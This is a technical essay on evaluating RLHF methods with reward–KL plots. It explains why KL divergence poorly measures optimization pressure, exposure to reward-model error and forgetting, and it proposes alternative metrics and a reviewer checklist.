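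Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no maximum, then it rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero at every quality level, and large errors occur only for mediocre responses, the highest proxy scores go to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found. The harm to a policy at a given KL therefore depends on which responses the proxy misjudges, which KL doesn't measure.

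### Should the plot penalize wasted KL?

One reply is that a reward–KL plot should count wasted KL against a method. If PPO uses 7 nats on a pointless opening phrase, a method that doesn't do this is better. Rafailov and colleagues use this argument to justify including KL in their comparison of DPO with PPO. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* interprets its own plot the same way.

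The reply is right when the aim is to limit KL itself. PPO and DPO share an objective that penalizes all KL, whatever caused it. Some KL that leaves reward unchanged is also harmful, such as when a model that could solve a problem in several ways now uses only one.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* takes this idea further by penalizing only the drift among correct responses, so the probability of a correct answer can rise without penalty. It reports a better balance between learning new tasks and keeping old abilities than existing penalties achieve. Its argument supports counting wasted KL against a method, but it also suggests that total KL is a crude measure of damage, because it rises even when a policy replaces wrong answers with right ones.

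The reply fails when KL is used to measure optimization pressure. For example, two methods could have gold reward that depends only on reward KL, with both following the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues and peaking at 4 nats of reward KL. All of the direct method's KL is reward KL, while three quarters of the wasteful method's KL is drift among responses with the same reward.

| Total KL (nats) | Direct method, share of peak gain | Wasteful method, share of peak gain |
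|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 44% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% |
| 16 | 0% | 100% |

For the same amount of selection, both methods have exactly the same gold reward, but the wasteful method's extra drift stretches its curve to the right when reward is plotted against KL. This makes it look much less prone to overoptimization, because it is still improving at 10 nats, where the direct method has lost a third of its gain.

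If the aim is to reach the peak with as little KL as possible, the direct method does better on the same numbers, because it reaches the same peak at a quarter of the KL. Plotting envelopes would make this clear, since the direct method's envelope stays at 100% from 4 nats onwards. The raw curves cross between 4 and 10 nats, so a reader who looked only at the right-hand side of the plot would draw the wrong conclusion.

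Tang and colleagues found higher peaks for online training than for offline training. This result holds whatever KL measures, because stretching the horizontal axis doesn't change a peak's height. Online training also led at equal KL, but this only compares the methods at equal drift. They may not have applied the same amount of optimization, because training on fresh responses and training on a fixed dataset can cause different amounts of unrewarded drift, even with the same loss function.

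*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* uses both readings of KL. It treats the square root of KL as a resource and reports that its method, IS-DPO, uses it more effectively than other methods. With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), most of the other methods overoptimized, but IS-DPO didn't, and its KL stayed much lower. That is a practical advantage for anyone training at that setting, but it doesn't show that IS-DPO can withstand more optimization. Its policies may have been optimized less strongly for the reward, as they would have been if training had stopped early.

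The paper's results with a stronger penalty (β = 0.1) are better evidence for the method. At that setting, IS-DPO had a higher KL and a higher win rate than the other methods, so lower drift can't explain its advantage. The higher win rate also doesn't depend on KL measuring optimization pressure.

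## What to report beside KL

Researchers often use KL as a rough guide to how strongly a method selected for the reward, how far it relied on faulty scores and how much ability the model lost. All three can be measured more directly, mostly with the samples that a reward–KL plot already requires. Papers should report compute separately, because KL does not reflect it.

### Amount of selection

The simplest measure of selection is the gain in proxy score over the reference model. This is the average score of the method's responses minus the average score of the reference model's responses to the same prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the reference model's scores within a prompt. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score than against KL.

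The reward gain is easier to interpret as an equivalent n, the n at which best-of-n with the same reward model earns the same average score. For normally distributed rewards, a gain of 1.77 standard deviations corresponds to best-of-16. A PPO policy with that gain at 10 nats of KL scores about as well as best-of-16, which has a KL of 1.84 nats.

A few very large scores can dominate the average proxy gain, and a low gain for DPO may only mean that its preference data implied a different reward from the proxy.

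The KL between the reward distributions before and after tuning avoids the problem with enormous scores, because it can be computed from ranks:

1. For each prompt, score a large set of responses from the reference model.
2. Score the tuned policy's responses, and record what share of the reference responses each one outscores.
3. Sort these shares into bands, such as ten equal ones.
4. For each band, multiply the tuned policy's share of responses by the logarithm of that share divided by the reference model's share. Add up the results.

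Mroueh derives the bound on best-of-n's KL from this quantity, so best-of-n is a good test of the code. With ten equal bands, best-of-16 should give 1.73 nats, compared with 1.84 without bands.

An estimate from ten equal bands cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, so best-of-1,000 would be estimated at 2.3 instead of 5.9. Narrower bands at the top fix this, but they require thousands of reference responses per prompt. Small samples of tuned responses make the estimate too high. With ten bands and ten tuned responses per prompt, it averages about 0.53 nats even if tuning changed nothing. Pooling the ranks from all prompts removes most of that error, but the pooled estimate is too low if selection was much stronger on some prompts than on others.

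### Exposure to reward-model error

Developers usually check a reward model on responses like the reference model's. A tuned policy may give some of those responses far more often, and any error in their scores then matters far more. The chi-squared divergence measures this exposure:

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1.

The chi-squared divergence is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the tuned policy's responses, minus 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) calls the average ratio "coverage" and defines chi-squared with an extra factor of ½, so values from different papers may need rescaling.

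Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the tuned policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + χ²). KL gives no such guarantee, as can be seen by comparing two policies with equal KL. A broad policy picks at random from the best third of the reference model's responses. A narrow policy behaves like the reference model 90% of the time and the other 10% gives one particular response, which the reference model produces once in 1.5 million draws.

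| Policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest possible average error if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.10 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Narrow | 1.10 | 15,000 | 12.2 |

In the worst case for the narrow policy, the reward model overrates that one response by 122 points and scores everything else correctly. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.1, and a test on reference samples would almost certainly miss the problem.

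Rényi divergences put KL and chi-squared on one scale, in nats. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = log[ Σ π(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) ] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as α approaches infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). For the broad policy, all three values are 1.10 nats. For the narrow policy, they are 1.10, 9.6 and 11.9 nats.

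Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely, which limits its exposure to rare errors. The tilted policy has no such limit, so although it achieves the most proxy reward per nat, it is much more exposed to these errors. With normally distributed rewards and the same KL as best-of-16, its chi-squared is 38, compared with 7.3 for best-of-16. At the KL of best-of-1,000, the figures are about 136,000 and 499.

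Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn chi-squared into a guarantee about the gold reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and gold rewards over the reference model's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

gold gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the gold reward and a part uncorrelated with it. A policy can raise the average of the uncorrelated part by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the part proportional to the gold reward. With r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy rewards, best-of-16 must gain at least 0.19 standard deviations of gold reward. For the tilted policy at the same KL, the lower bound is −2.2, so improvement isn't guaranteed, though gold reward may still rise because the bound allows for the worst possible errors.

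Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalizing chi-squared instead of KL during training. The penalty on a response is proportional to its log-ratio under KL, but grows exponentially with the log-ratio under chi-squared. They tested both on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold reward. The table gives the median and standard deviation over five seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

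| Training | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. The difference between them is smaller than the spread between KL runs, so the main reason to prefer chi-squared in this experiment is that its results were steadier.

Huang and colleagues bound the loss of best-of-n with two terms. One shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other, √n · ε, grows because the selection reaches rarer responses whose scores are less reliable. Even at the ideal n, the worst-case loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), while their own method, which penalizes chi-squared, achieves a loss proportional to ε. On school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, but their method's did not fall.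 They acknowledge that using mean squared error may make these bounds too pessimistic.

Soft best-of-n reduces exposure to reward-model errors because it doesn't always return the highest-scoring draw. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* tested it with a 1-billion-parameter model on prompts designed to expose safety weaknesses, using another language model as the gold judge. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. But softening adds a loss of its own, so the paper's bounds favour ordinary best-of-n when the reward model is perfect. The paper therefore recommends soft best-of-n mainly when the reward model is poor.

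Chi-squared is hard to estimate for long responses. Suppose the log-ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 6.8 nats and a standard deviation of 3.7, roughly as Amini and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment implies. The average ratio is then about 800,000, but half the responses have a ratio below 900, and the roughly one in 9,000 responses with the largest ratios account for half the average. An estimate from a few hundred samples would be far too low. It is more practical to report the 99th percentile of the log-ratio and have a gold judge score the responses above it. This can still miss a response that the policy gives once in 10,000 times.

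### Retained ability

The best evidence about retained ability comes from testing the reference model and the tuned policies on tasks unrelated to the tuning. The results should list each task separately, because an average can hide a large loss in one skill. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used six benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. Such tests cover only a few skills, and a lower score doesn't always mean a permanent loss. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) cites earlier work in which a little retraining restored abilities that had seemed lost.

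KL would be a convenient substitute for measuring forgetting directly if it predicted forgetting well. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from a small image-classification experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL on the digits predicted this forgetting for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. R² was 0.93 for KL in the direction used for reward–KL plots, and at most 0.58 for measures of weight change.

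They also tested whether low KL itself reduces forgetting. For the digit task, they worked out which correct labels would require the least KL and trained a network on them with supervised learning. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning's advantage came from its low KL.

For 3-billion-parameter language models tuned on maths, chemistry or tool use, R² was 0.71. On the chemistry task, SimPO, an offline preference method related to DPO, drifted further than the online methods at equal accuracy and forgot more. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why drift on a new task damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

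Later results are mixed. *Retaining by Doing* compared GRPO with two kinds of supervised training on three tasks, using two small models. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every case, but across all runs the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. One model had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO training on number puzzles, and its other skills improved slightly. Supervised training on instructions gave the same model a lower KL, 61.1, yet its scores on other tasks fell by 26.2%. KL therefore seems unreliable for comparing models tuned on different tasks, though estimates from only 100 examples may explain some of the scatter.

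The choice of prompts used to measure KL may be a bigger problem. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text on five recent reasoning tasks, one after another. Standard reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts didn't prevent it and made the new tasks harder to learn. The researchers argue that forgetting depends on how far the model drifts on the old tasks' prompts. KL measured on the new task's prompts reflects that drift only if the tasks are similar.

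For a score between 0 and 1, the change in average score on an old task is provably at most √(KL/2), where KL is measured per response and averaged over the old policy's responses to that task's prompts. A KL of 0.02 nats limits the change to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. *TMS* (2026) gives a similar but looser bound for KL in the usual direction. Either bound can show that a very small drift is harmless, but not that a large drift does damage.

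In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning had a higher KL than the supervised version but kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept more of the attention heads that the original model had relied on for the task, about 68% compared with 52%. This is only one model, but it shows why measuring a low KL doesn't replace testing the abilities directly.

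### Cost per answer

For best-of-n, the basic measure of compute is n generated responses and n reward-model calls per answer. After training, PPO, GRPO and DPO models need only one response and no reward-model calls. Which method uses less total compute depends on how many queries the model will serve.

Suppose a GRPO run has 1,000 steps, each with 64 prompts and 8 responses per prompt. If generating, scoring and learning from a response takes four times as much compute as generating one, the run uses as much compute as generating about 2 million responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per query, so it uses more compute than the training run after about 137,000 queries. Counting best-of-n's reward-model calls would lower that break-even point. If the developer needed 18 such runs to find good settings, it would rise to about 2.5 million queries, again without counting those calls.

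The number of responses doesn't reflect their length or the size of the reward model. It is also a poor measure of latency, since a server can generate the n responses in parallel. Papers should therefore also report token counts and latency if these differ much between methods.

Distillation can move the extra computation of best-of-n from inference to training. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to imitate the best-of-n distribution, so that it needs to generate only one response per prompt. The loss combines both directions of KL between the policy and the best-of-n distribution. One part is ordinary supervised training on the responses that best-of-n selects, and the other is reinforcement learning with a reward based on how a response ranks among samples from the reference model.

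Sessa and colleagues train in rounds because aiming directly for a large n would take a lot of compute. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024. On a summarization task, training in rounds gave essentially the same tradeoff between reward rank and KL as aiming for a fixed n. On Google's Gemma models, they report a better reward–KL tradeoff than standard reinforcement learning.

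A distilled policy only approximates best-of-n, so the best-of-n formula no longer bounds its KL, which has to come from samples.

### A checklist for reviewers

A paper that compares methods on a reward–KL plot should give:

- **Reward:** the score on the vertical axis, which methods optimized it, and whether all methods had the same preference data.
- **KL:** the direction, the unit, whether it is per response or per token, the prompts, the sampling temperature and the standard error. For best-of-n, also whether the value is an estimate or the formula's upper bound.
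- **Tuning:** the settings, seeds and number of runs for each method, with separate prompts for choosing runs and for plotting them.
- **Selection:** the gain in proxy score, preferably with the equivalent n.
- **Exposure:** the 99th percentile of the log-ratio, and gold scores for the responses above it.
- **Retained ability:** results on unrelated tasks before and after tuning, listed separately.
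- **Cost:** responses and reward-model calls per answer, plus the cost of training, including the runs that the authors discarded.
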